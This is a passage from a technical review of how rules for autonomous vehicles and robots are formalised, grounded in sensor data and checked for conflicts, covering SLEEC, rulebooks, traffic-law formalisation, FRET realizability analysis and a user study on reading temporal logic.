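|---|---|---|
| Rules by the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules by the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |

The experts agreed that every reported problem was real, but few seem to have been deep clashes of values. The drone had so few abilities that several experts wrote nearly the same rule, and the dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts used different names for the same ability. Agreeing on a vocabulary beforehand might have prevented many of those conflicts.

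The 21 rules for the dressing robot form 210 pairs, but only 49 needed checking. With the original deadlines, checking a set for conflicts and redundancy took at most 2,300 seconds. Longer deadlines slow the tool because it counts time in single seconds. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours.

Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts that involve more than two rules. Suppose one rule requires a vehicle to pass a wreck to the north or to the south, a second forbids passing to the north, and a third forbids passing to the south. The vehicle can obey any two of these rules but not all three. A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses the whole set at once. It also looks for rule sets that fail to prevent a known harm and for rule sets that block something the system is supposed to do (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026, *Social,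 Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*). Neither tool determines whether the rules are realizable, which also depends on what the environment can do.

### Repairing a conflict changes the rules

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate both tools with a home-care robot. One rule requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the ban covers the full two minutes in which the robot must report the fire.

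Their solution is to shorten the ban to one minute. This always leaves at least a minute to report a fire, but a person who has refused help is protected from an unwanted call for only one minute. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would have resolved the conflict without shortening this protection. In the robot software the researchers describe, a smoke alarm does override the ban as a "higher-priority trigger". The rules don't state this priority, so somebody who reviewed only the rules would not know about it.

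Analysis of the whole rule set revealed a more serious problem. The original rule forbade the robot to call for help without the person's agreement. An unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot was barred from calling when help was most needed. The revised ban applies only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to tell whether someone is responding.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict between a rule that requires a robot to notify a caregiver and one that blocks the message to protect the user's privacy and autonomy. Software can detect such a conflict but has no basis for choosing between safety and privacy.

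De Sanctis and colleagues later built software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. They wrote nine rules for the rehabilitation robot and revised them after interviews with four experts. They then tested the software on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected response every time. On average, it issued an instruction 76.1 ms after conditions changed. Since the expected responses came from the same nine rules, the test shows that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are good. The interviews are limited evidence that the rules are good, because all four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC and none was interviewed as a nurse or patient.

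### Rulebooks: choosing the least bad run

Sometimes a vehicle has to choose among courses of action that all break a rule. A rulebook ranks them by how badly they violate each rule and how important that rule is. Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, introduced rulebooks in 2019 in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

In a rulebook, each rule r gives every run x a violation score r(x), which is zero if the run keeps the rule and positive otherwise. A priority order states which rules are more important than which others. The order can be partial, so some pairs of rules may have no priority between them. Run x is at least as good as run y if the following condition holds:

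for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a more important rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, wherever x does worse than y, it makes up for this by doing better on something more important.

Suppose the vehicle has four rules. Rescue is the most important. The contact rule and the lane rule come next, with no priority between them, and punctuality comes last. The vehicle has three possible trajectories:

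| Rule and score | A: stay away | B: approach from open water | C: approach along the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: people left in the water | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact: metres inside the 1,000 m limit | 0 | 980 | 950 |
| Lane: metres inside the 1,000 m limit while too shallow | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Punctuality: minutes late | 0 | 40 | 30 |

B is better than A because it does better on rescue, which is more important than contact and punctuality, where B does worse. C is better than A for the same reason. B and C are incomparable because C does better on contact, B does better on the lane, and neither does better on rescue. C's ten-minute lead in punctuality doesn't change this, because punctuality is less important than the lane rule.

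The planners could leave the choice between B and C to the software, or they could add a priority. If they rank the contact rule above the lane rule, C is preferred to B. Adding a priority never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook, so B and C both remain better than A. Engineers can therefore start with priorities everyone accepts and add others later.

The scores need as much care as the priorities, because the way a score combines violations can change which run ranks better. Suppose one run comes 10 m too close 20 times and another comes 150 m too close once. If the score adds up the violations, the second run is better, with 150 m against 200 m. If it counts only the worst violation, the first run is better, with 10 m against 150 m.

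When rules are strictly ranked, a slight violation of a higher-priority rule counts as worse than a severe violation of a lower-priority one. If the contact rule ranks above punctuality, a run that comes one metre too close is judged worse than a run that keeps its distance but arrives ten hours late, which few commanders would want. Engineers can avoid this by ignoring violations below a threshold, or by giving several rules the same rank and combining their scores with weights, but they then have to choose the threshold or weights.

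### Comparing rulebooks with human judgement

Bassam Helou and colleagues tested a rulebook against people's preferences in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They prepared 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked annotators which of two ways they preferred. Experts had designed 14 driving rules with violation scores. The researchers used these scores in a rulebook, which they wrote without using the annotators' answers, and in statistical models trained on those answers, such as decision trees and logistic regression.

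The models predicted people's preferences with high accuracy from the 14 scores alone. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate but easier to understand, because an engineer can identify the rule that decided each comparison. The data also suggested changes to the rules and possible new ones. Agreement with the annotators shows that a ranking matches common opinion about a limited range of traffic situations, not that it is lawful or safe. Common opinion may also be a poor guide to rare emergencies.

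Later work used ranked rules to control vehicles directly. Wei Xiao and colleagues, in *Rule-Based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), first try to satisfy every rule and then relax the least important ones until a solution exists. They group the rules and rank the groups, so any two rules can be compared. Sushant Veer and colleagues, in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), turn a ranking into a single reward. Satisfying a rule adds more to the reward than satisfying all the less important rules combined, so an ordinary planner can respect the ranking by maximising the reward.

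### Who decides, and what happens when nobody has

The approaches differ in where the priorities come from and what they do without them:

| | Defeasible deontic logic | SLEEC | Rulebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the priorities? | whoever encodes the rules, sometimes following priorities in the law | the experts who write the rules, through the order of the "unless" clauses | whoever designs the rulebook, through an order over all the rules |
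| What if two rules have no priority between them? | normally neither conclusion follows | the tools report a conflict and people revise the rules | some runs may be incomparable, and the planner needs another way to choose |
| Can many small violations outweigh a large one? | the logic does not measure violations | the language does not measure violations | not across priority levels; within a level it depends on the scores |

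The underwater mission could use both defeasible rules and a rulebook. The defeasible rules could determine whether the vehicle may approach the fishing boat, and the rulebook could then determine whether it does so from open water or along the lane. The commander would have to check that the two are consistent, because a rulebook that ranked the contact rule above rescue would keep the vehicle away even if the defeasible rules permitted the approach.

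A commander cannot use any of these methods to determine what the priorities should be. Calinescu and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate an agreed order of values. They note that methods for doing this, and for deciding when a set of exceptions is sufficient, still need development. They regard cancelling the project as a legitimate result if the parties cannot agree on the requirements.

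## Connecting the words of a rule to what the system can measure

The underwater vehicle must keep 1,000 m from any ship it has detected, but its orders do not specify which part of the ship to measure from. This hardly matters for a fishing boat, but a container ship can be 300 m long, so its bow may be 150 m closer than its middle. Somebody has to choose which point to use, and the vehicle then has to estimate the distance from sonar echoes and its own uncertain position.

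Definition and estimation are separate problems, and better sensors help only with estimation. Definition means choosing a measurable meaning for a word in a rule. Estimation, which researchers usually call grounding, means deciding from sensor data or other inputs whether a proposition with that meaning is true.

### How "large enough" becomes a number

German traffic law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised this duty and eight other motorway rules. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and rewrote each rule in more exact terms of German law that lawyers could still check. They then defined predicates (propositions with blanks to fill in, such as "vehicle x keeps a safe distance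 from vehicle y") and combined them into MTL formulas.

Their safe distance is

d = v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + v × t,

where v and w are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, a and b are their strongest possible braking, and t is the follower's reaction time. The first two terms give the difference between the braking distances. The last is the distance that the follower covers before it starts to brake. The formula for the whole rule also gives a driver three seconds to restore the distance after another vehicle cuts in.

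With the paper's values (a = 10 m/s², b = 10.5 m/s² and t = 0.3 s), two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h) need a gap of about 11 m. The 0.3 s reaction time suits a computer better than a person, and a reaction time of one second would raise the gap to 32 m. A German rule of thumb, which sets the gap in metres at half the speed in km/h, gives 54 m.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses Mobileye's definition of a safe distance, with a braking value chosen to roughly match that rule of thumb. With its parameters, the safe distance for the same two cars is about 53 m. A car 20 m behind another would be safe under one study's definition and far too close under the other's, although both studies applied their definitions to the same recordings of German motorways.

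Other words need similar choices. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, extended the method to junctions. These are some of the definitions from the two studies:

| Words | Measurable definition |
|---|---|
| Congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Slightly higher speed | less than 20 km/h faster |
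| Stopping at a stop sign | standing still for three seconds, no more than 1 m before the line |
| Endangering another vehicle at a junction | for example, making it brake at 1 m/s² or more when it is within 15 m |

Legal sources shaped the definitions, but both papers list the numerical values as "user-defined". Even "standing still" has a speed threshold, to allow for measurement error. The threshold is 0.01 m/s in the motorway study and 0.1 m/s in the junction study, so only the motorway study's definition would count a car creeping at 0.05 m/s as moving.

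*Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) classifies an encounter between vessels as head-on if the other vessel approaches from within 10 degrees of straight ahead, and as a crossing if it approaches from between 10 and 112.5 degrees to the right. The 112.5-degree limit follows from the collision regulations' definition of overtaking. The 10-degree limit is an interpretation, because the regulations describe head-on courses only as opposite or nearly opposite.

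Some words are hard to reduce to a single threshold. The German distance rule applies only "generally", which leaves room for exceptions such as convoys. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles this with two versions of the rule, one to detect definite compliance and one to detect definite violations. The version for violations excludes convoys and speeds of 10 m/s or less. Cases that neither version covers remain undecided, which seems more honest than forcing a yes or no.

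Software also has to decide which rules apply to the situation. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to 227 categories of road situation. A language model without special training found 96% of the correct categories, but only 19% of its matches were correct. When a provision merely mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often linked it to junctions and pedestrian crossings. With the researchers' trained version, 76% of the matches were correct, and the model still found 95% of the correct categories.

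### How often people break the formal rules

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues checked over 2,500 recorded vehicles, each for several seconds. Of these, 62.9% kept the safe distance throughout, 77.9% obeyed the speed rule, and 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. The low distance figure may partly reflect the larger gap required when a driver is catching up. The required gap can be as short as 11 m, but it is 42 m for a car travelling at 35 m/s behind one at 25 m/s.

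Every vehicle complied with the three rules on stopping, on reversing or turning round, and on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. The situations these rules cover did not occur in the recordings, so the results show little about drivers. Similarly, about 90% of vehicles in the junction study kept the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign. If four in five vehicles never passed one, for example, half of those that did would have broken the rule. Most violators rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it.

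A high violation rate may mean that people drive badly or that the definition is stricter than a court would be, and the recordings cannot show which. Errors in the recordings can also look like violations. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) compared four sets of driving data and found that one contained speeds of almost 100 m/s and vehicles more than 3 m across a solid line, probably because of noise and wrongly drawn outlines.

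Acceleration is especially vulnerable. Kurenkov and colleagues calculated it from changes in speed, which they calculated from changes in position, at ten frames per second. If a single position is wrong by e metres, the calculated acceleration is wrong by up to

2e/0.1² = 200e m/s².

An error of 3 cm is therefore enough to reach the 6 m/s² threshold for critical acceleration or braking. In two datasets recorded mainly by sensors on vehicles, 9.6% and 11.7% of the road users in the training data crossed this threshold. In a dataset recorded by drones, the figure was 0.00%. The locations also differ, but measurement noise probably explains much of the gap.

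### Missed and false detections

The contact rule does not cover ships that the underwater vehicle fails to detect (missed detections). If the vehicle reports a ship that is not there (a false detection), the rule sends it away from empty water, and it may fail to achieve a goal as a result.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate how such errors affect the chance of keeping a rule. In their example, a car must stop before a certain point if there is a pedestrian on the pavement, and must not stop there otherwise. Their calculation starts from the detector's confusion matrix C, in which C(y, x) is the proportion of objects of true class x that the detector labels y. The controller believes every label, so the probability that the car moves from state s to state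 s′ is

Pr(s, s′) = the sum of C(y, x) over all labels y that make the controller choose that move.

These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Existing software can then calculate the probability that the car satisfies a temporal formula.

Suppose the car needs three correct labels in a row to stop in time, and the detector recognises pedestrians 95% of the time. The chance of stopping is 0.95³, or about 86%. If one correct label out of three were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.05³, or about 99.99%. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in deep shadow will probably miss the same pedestrian a moment later, and if its errors always repeated, the chance would fall to 95%.

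*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses a more detailed error model. It trains a classifier to predict whether a lidar detector would miss a given obstacle, and includes the predicted misses in simulations that test a car against four motorway rules.

Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false ones. Engineers often accept this trade for safety, but Badithela and colleagues point out that doing so does not always maximise the chance of satisfying the specification. In their example, the car also breaks a rule if it stops for a pedestrian who is not there.

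### Margins and ranges

The simplest protection against estimation error is a margin. If the underwater vehicle's distance estimate can be wrong by up to 100 m, keeping an estimated 1,100 m from a ship guarantees a true distance of at least 1,000 m, provided the vehicle has detected the ship.

A margin can also be a length of time. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), the duty to give way begins only after an encounter has lasted at least as long as the reaction time. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) also requires encounters to persist. This filters out brief false detections, but it delays the response to real encounters.

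Dietrich and colleagues calculate a range of robustness values instead of a single number. For each future moment, they take the set R of states that the other vessel might reach and find the smallest and largest robustness of each proposition h within it:

[min h(x), max h(x)] for x in R.

If a ship could be anywhere between 950 m and 1,150 m away, the contact rule has a robustness between −50 and 150 m. The proposition holds for every state in the set if the range is entirely above zero, and fails for every state if the range is entirely below zero. This range includes zero, so the proposition could be true or false given the data.

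The set contains the true state only with a stated probability, and this guarantee depends on how well the researchers modelled disturbances such as waves. They used the extremes measured in experiments as limits in a simulator, which generated thousands of trajectories. A wave larger than any they had measured would fall outside the model. They report that their method detected risk better than ordinary STL in simulations and tests with model vessels, especially in waves.

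### Rules about what the detector reports

Some logics describe the detector's output directly. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) can express rules such as "an object does not change class from one image to the next". *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds a spatial logic to TQTL, and *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) provides software that checks such rules while the detector runs. These rules can expose a detector that labels the same object a car, then a pedestrian, then a car again, but not one that consistently labels a cyclist a pedestrian.

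In a scene graph, nodes represent objects and links represent relations between them, such as "in the same lane as". *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) uses these graphs to state and monitor spatial rules for automated driving. The format makes relations explicit, but software still has to determine whether a car that straddles a line is "in" a lane.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write formulas about distances between embeddings instead of using hand-made propositions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from an observation. The formulas' verdicts agreed closely with the true outcomes in several robot-handling tasks. Waldner and colleagues object that this moves the grounding problem elsewhere instead of solving it. They prefer named propositions because a person can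 trace a verdict back to the facts behind it.

### A robot arm with a forbidden cell

Waldner and colleagues measured the effects of definition and estimation in one experiment. A simulated robot arm pushed a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 cm wide. Each task was to push the cube to the opposite side of the grid, and the shortest route crossed the centre cell, which was forbidden. Each agent completed 400 runs, made up of 50 variations of each of eight tasks.

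The planner saw a camera image and the arm's own position, but not the position of the cube. It used a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of an action, and a second program that read the cube's position from that prediction. After each push it planned again. The agents differed in how they used the rules, which Waldner and colleagues wrote in defeasible deontic logic:

- The unconstrained agent ignored the rules and chose the plan that would end closest to the goal.
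- The rule-following agent discarded every push that it predicted would put the cube somewhere illegal.
- A third agent treated each predicted violation as equivalent to ending 6.7 cm further from the goal.

A coloured sign could change the rules during a run. A yellow sign required the cube to visit a yellow cell. The sign then turned green, which lifted the ban on the centre, or red if the cube had already been there. A red sign froze the arm.

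The rule-following agent complied in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the unconstrained agent. It reached the goal in only 66.2% of runs, compared with 99.8% for the unconstrained agent, largely because a violation could turn the sign red and end its progress. It did respond to the sign, since the cube entered the centre after 7.4% of the decisions where this was possible when the centre was forbidden, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green.

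In a separate test, the researchers withdrew that permission and added a duty to return to the starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and the agent had pushed it out by the next step in 114 of those 152. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

Perception errors explain most of the failures. With exact positions from the simulator, the same rules and planner achieved 93% compliance, 28.3 percentage points more than with predicted positions. The predicted positions had a mean error of 3.1 cm and a median error of 1.9 cm. A cube in the middle of a side cell is only about 2.2 cm from the forbidden centre, so an average error in the wrong direction is enough to cause a violation.

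The researchers then enlarged the cube's outline in the planner by a margin of 4 cm. Compliance rose to 88.7%, and the agent also reached its goal more often. Each cell has only 4.3 cm of spare width, so if the whole cube has to stay on the grid, a margin above that leaves no permitted position in the side cells. The worst 1% of errors were at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell.

False readings also led the rule-following agent to derive duties that did not apply. One rule required it to leave the forbidden cell if it had entered. The agent derived this duty 129 times, but in 68 of these cases (53%) the cube was not in the cell. A compliance rate does not reflect these errors, because moving away unnecessarily breaks no rule.

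### One prohibition, four readings

Waldner and colleagues also rescored the same runs under different readings of "the cube must not be in the centre cell". The rule could apply to the whole cube or only its centre point, and to its entire path or only the places where it rested between pushes. Each reading is defensible. If the cell contains wet paint, no part of the cube may touch it at any time, but if the aim is to leave the cell free for other objects, only the resting positions matter.

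| What must stay out of the cell | Rule-following | Violations at a price | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, entire path | 65.5% | 44.8% | 11.3% |
| Centre point, entire path | 94.8% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 83.3% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| Centre point, at rest | 97.8% | 68.0% | 35.2% |

The first row differs slightly from the 64.7% above because it covers this prohibition alone. Changing the reading moves the rule-following agent's score by up to 32.3 percentage points, more than the 28.3 points gained by removing perception error. It also changes how the agents compare, since the rule-following agent complies 6.9 times as often as the unconstrained one in the second row but only 2.8 times as often in the last. The researchers did not rerun the agents, so the table does not show how well a planner designed for each reading would have done.

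### What "compliant" means

A verdict of "compliant" means the estimated run satisfied the chosen definition. Suppose the underwater vehicle estimates that it is 1,040 m from the middle of the container ship, accurate to within 60 m, and that the ship's bow points towards it. If the rule refers to the middle of the ship, the true distance is between 980 m and 1,100 m and the verdict is uncertain. If it refers to the nearest part, the distance is between 830 m and 950 m and the vehicle has certainly broken the rule. A better sonar could remove the uncertainty in the first case, but it would not show which definition to use.

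A system's own records can also make it look better than it is. The rule-following arm discarded every push it predicted to be illegal, so it predicted that every push it made would be legal. The 64.7% rate is known only because the simulator recorded the cube's actual position, and no such record exists at sea.

A useful verdict therefore includes the definition, parameter values and estimation error behind it, and can be "undecided". Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing each rule with the measurable definition its drafters intended. In the underwater mission, the commander, rather than whoever programs the distance calculation, would then be responsible for choosing between the bow and the middle of the ship.

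## Testing the specification before testing the system

A set of formulas can be wrong even with perfect sensors and an agreed way to measure distance. Two rules may contradict each other, or a rule may require something no vehicle can do. A formula may also be coherent but mean something its author did not intend. Engineers can look for these faults before they build or simulate anything, both with software and by asking people to judge examples.

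### Can any run comply?

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. To check a set of rules for contradictions, software joins them with "and" and searches for one trace that satisfies the result. Melani and colleagues give two rules for a railway system, in which a is an angle and time runs in whole steps:

`G[3,50] F[5,20] (a ≥ 80)`

`G[10,60] (a ≥ 80 → G[20,40] (a < 60))`

No signal satisfies both rules, although they look compatible. The first rule requires the angle to reach 80 at least once in every 16 consecutive steps between steps 8 and 70, so it must do so at some step s between 10 and 25. The second rule requires the angle to stay low for a period after each high value, which in this case runs from step s + 20 to step s + 40. That period lasts 21 steps, but the first rule allows at most 15 steps in a row without a high angle.

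A common method represents the signal with one variable per time step and passes the resulting inequalities to a solver. For example, `G[2,3] F[0,1] (a ≥ 80)` becomes "(a₂ ≥ 80 or a₃ ≥ 80) and (a₃ ≥ 80 or a₄ ≥ 80)". Long intervals need many variables, so Melani and colleagues' program skips steps at which no new constraint begins.

### Can the vehicle comply whatever happens?

The underwater vehicle's contact rule, G(contact → distance ≥ 1000), is satisfiable because any trip across an empty sea satisfies it. But if a drifting boat starts its engine and the vehicle first detects it at 500 m, the vehicle has already broken the rule, and no earlier steering decision could have reliably prevented this. The rule is therefore unrealizable, meaning no strategy satisfies it in every environment.

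To check realizability, an engineer first divides the variables into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system chooses. A state is viable if

for every input, there is an output that obeys the rules and leads to another viable state.

The software starts by treating all states as viable, then keeps removing those that fail this test until none of the remaining states fail. The rules are realizable if the system can still start in a viable state. In the example, the input "contact at 500 m" leaves no permitted output, so the software removes every state in which that input could arrive next.

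Engineers usually repair such a rule by adding an assumption about the environment. It is not enough to assume that contacts first appear at least 1,000 m away, because a fast ship could then run the vehicle down. Suppose that a ship holds its course and speed w, heads straight for the vehicle, and is at distance D when the vehicle detects it. If the vehicle's top speed v is lower than w, the greatest separation it can guarantee in open water is

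D × v/w.

With illustrative speeds of 2 m/s for the vehicle and 10 m/s for the ship, detection at 5,000 m gives exactly 1,000 m of separation. The rule is realizable if ships come one at a time, hold their course and speed, travel at no more than 10 m/s, and first appear at least 5,000 m away. The last condition resembles a requirement already in the orders, that the vehicle be able to detect contacts within 5,000 m. The proof depends on that ability, so the sonar has to be tested separately.

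The assumption also means that the specification no longer constrains the vehicle in the case that caused the problem. The specification now has the form "assumption → rule", which is true whenever the assumption is false. If a boat appears at 500 m, the vehicle complies even if it keeps heading towards the boat. The commander can fix this by adding a rule that does not depend on the assumption, such as requiring the vehicle to start turning away within 30 seconds of detecting a contact inside 1,000 m.

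Misclassifying an input as an output can hide a flaw in a rule, just as an assumption can. If an engineer declares "contact" an output by mistake, the software will report that the original rule is realizable, because the vehicle could then satisfy it by never detecting anything.

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) gives an example of a missing assumption in a flight control system with four redundant channels, designed for a NASA aircraft simulation. One component had 17 requirements in English. When these were formalised, two of the formulas contradicted each other if a data link had failed and was also reporting that the component had failed. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed. The proposed repair was to assume that a failed link never sends this report, which leaves the component's behaviour unspecified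 if one does.

### An aircraft that could land only by flying backwards

In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues applied FRET's realizability analysis to requirements for a NASA concept aircraft that takes off and lands on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings. Over eight months of part-time work, they wrote 53 requirements from informal diagrams and revised them with the engineers designing the controls. They describe several problems and the changes they made, but do not give a total number of conflicts.

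The requirements covered the approach to landing, in which the aircraft slows from 120 knots and passes through two intermediate modes before the rotors carry all its weight. The first version specified when the aircraft must change mode but not that it must otherwise stay in its current one. These requirements passed FRET's realizability check, but the sample run it displayed went directly from wing-borne to rotor-borne flight at about 120 knots, so the researchers added "stay" rules.

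The next problem was with hover control, which the aircraft needs for its final mode. The researchers had declared it an input, and FRET reported that the requirements were unrealizable because the environment could leave it off. They changed it to an output. This is right if the automatic controls do the switching, but their description also allows a pilot to do it, and then the result depends on the pilot's cooperation.

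They also tried a deadline of 10 time steps for reaching the final mode. The aircraft could lose at most 10 knots per step, so it needed 10 steps to slow from 120 to 20 knots and one more to change mode. FRET found the requirements unrealizable with 10 steps and realizable with 11.

These versions ignored the wind. The researchers then defined ground speed as airspeed plus wind speed and assumed the wind never exceeded 30 knots in either direction. They expected the requirements to be unrealizable, because a 30-knot tailwind should keep the ground speed above the 20 knots allowed in the final mode. FRET reported that they were realizable. In its sample run, the airspeed became negative, meaning the aircraft was flying backwards. The real design can fly backwards only slowly, for small corrections during landing.

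When the researchers required the airspeed to be at least zero, the requirements became unrealizable, even with 16 steps. Lowering the assumed maximum wind to 20 knots made them realizable within 13 steps, since the aircraft needs 12 to slow to zero airspeed and one to change mode. The specification no longer covers how the aircraft should land in a 25-knot wind. This may be acceptable if the aircraft never flies in such weather, but it would still have to land if the wind rose during a flight.

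The check returned "realizable" despite both the missing "stay" rules and the backwards flight. The researchers found these problems only by looking at sample runs, so they added a display of such runs to FRET. For unrealizable requirements, FRET reports minimal conflicts, which are sets of requirements that become realizable if any one is removed. Pressburger and colleagues warn that these sets can leave out requirements that the design needs, and that users must still largely work out the cause themselves.

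### A robot that had to confirm at once, but not yet

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) applied FRET to a robot that helps people dress. They turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis into 117 different FRETISH requirements. FRET identified two conflicts, both involving a rule that the robot must immediately confirm a command whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Two other rules require it to use several modes of communication before confirming, one when a spoken command is incomplete and the other when background noise drowns out speech. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot must confirm it immediately but also use several modes of communication first.

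The researchers proposed replacing the first rule with one that requires several modes of communication before the robot confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but did not report the result. The new rule removes the timing conflict but also the requirement to confirm. In FRET, "before" only forbids confirming too early, so a robot that never responds to an ambiguous command satisfies the new rule.

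Many other failures occurred because the requirements did not specify the robot's initial state. Some checks ran out of time and one crashed. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran the analysis separately for each of six categories, such as safety and communication, so they would have missed a conflict between a safety rule and a communication rule.

### Rules that never apply and rules that add nothing

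A run without any contacts satisfies the contact rule vacuously, because the rule's condition never arises. An engineer can check whether this is true of a whole model by replacing the rule's second half with "false". If the model also satisfies the resulting formula, G(contact → false), then no contact ever occurs in it, and the original check did not test how the model responds to contacts.

Vacuity can also affect realizability. Suppose an engineer assumes contacts first appear at least 5,000 m away, but models a sonar with a range of 4,000 m. The vehicle can never detect a contact, so the contact rule is trivially realizable. Checking whether F contact is satisfiable together with the assumptions reveals the mistake.

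However, a vacuity check that assumes the contact rule is never broken would also flag duties that apply only after a violation, such as the duty to withdraw. Engineers should keep these duties.

A rule φ is redundant if the other rules together with ¬φ are unsatisfiable, and software can check this for each rule. For example, a rule to stay at least 500 m from fishing boats is redundant if another rule requires staying at least 1,000 m from all contacts. Melani and colleagues suggest their satisfiability program as an engine for an existing framework that checks STL formulas for vacuity, redundancy and validity (being true of every trace). The SLEEC tools check for redundancy among rules written in their own language.

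The dressing robot's requirements included both harmless and harmful duplicates. Hazards in two different stages of dressing led to the same rule, under which the robot pauses after detecting a potential collision and reminds the user to keep still, so one copy is enough. In another pair, one requirement was that the robot listen for speech while giving audio feedback, and the other was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which requires the robot to stop the feedback once it has detected speech. This sentence does not require the robot to listen, so a robot with its microphone switched off would comply. Software can report that the two formulas are identical, but only the original text shows that the listening requirement is missing.

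### Example traces and deliberate mistakes

Engineers can also test a formula as programmers test code, by writing small examples and deciding in advance which should pass. Here are four for the lane rule, G(outbound → (far ∨ deep)), where the limits are 1,000 m and 20 m:

| Trace | Position of the vehicle | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A | outbound, 1,400 m from the lane and 5 m deep | yes |
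| B | outbound, 600 m from the lane and 25 m deep | yes |
| C | outbound, first as in A, then 600 m from the lane and 5 m deep | no |
| D | outbound as in A, then going home 600 m from the lane and 5 m deep | yes |

The correct formula gives the expected verdict for all four. Mutation testing shows whether the examples would also expose a wrong one. The tester makes small changes to the formula, called mutants, and checks whether at least one example gets a different verdict:

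| Change | Traces that expose it |
|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" | A, B, D |
| "always" becomes "eventually" | C |
| the condition "outbound" is missing | D |
| the depth option is missing | B |
| the depth limit is 15 m instead of 20 m | none |

The last mutant survives because no example has a depth between 15 m and 20 m. A fifth trace, with the vehicle outbound at 600 m from the lane and 18 m deep, would expose it. Software can suggest such traces by searching for one that satisfies the formula but not the mutant, or the reverse. If no such trace exists, the formula and the mutant are equivalent.

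The tester can also change the system and keep the formulas. Suppose a faulty version of the vehicle never leaves its recovery position, in a quiet harbour far from the shipping lane. It obeys the lane rule and the contact rule, and F home is true from the start. If these were the only rules, the specification would accept a vehicle that does nothing. The undetected fault points to a missing requirement, here that the vehicle carry out the searches.

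Both methods depend on the expected verdicts being correct. If the person who writes the examples wrongly believes the lane rule also covers the journey home, they will mark trace D as a failure, and the correct formula will look wrong.

### How well people read formulas

People could catch many of these faults by reading a formula if they could reliably see what it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether they can with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting positions for a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, which did not move.

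Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some plan could obey it and still lose, or no plan could obey it. After instructions and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. The specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols) and appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned more for correct answers.

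On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to score 50%.

Familiarity with formal methods was weakly associated with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). Education was significant in the main analysis but not in a follow-up test. The complexity of the specification and the participant's age made no significant difference. Neither did the format, although participants preferred the English text.

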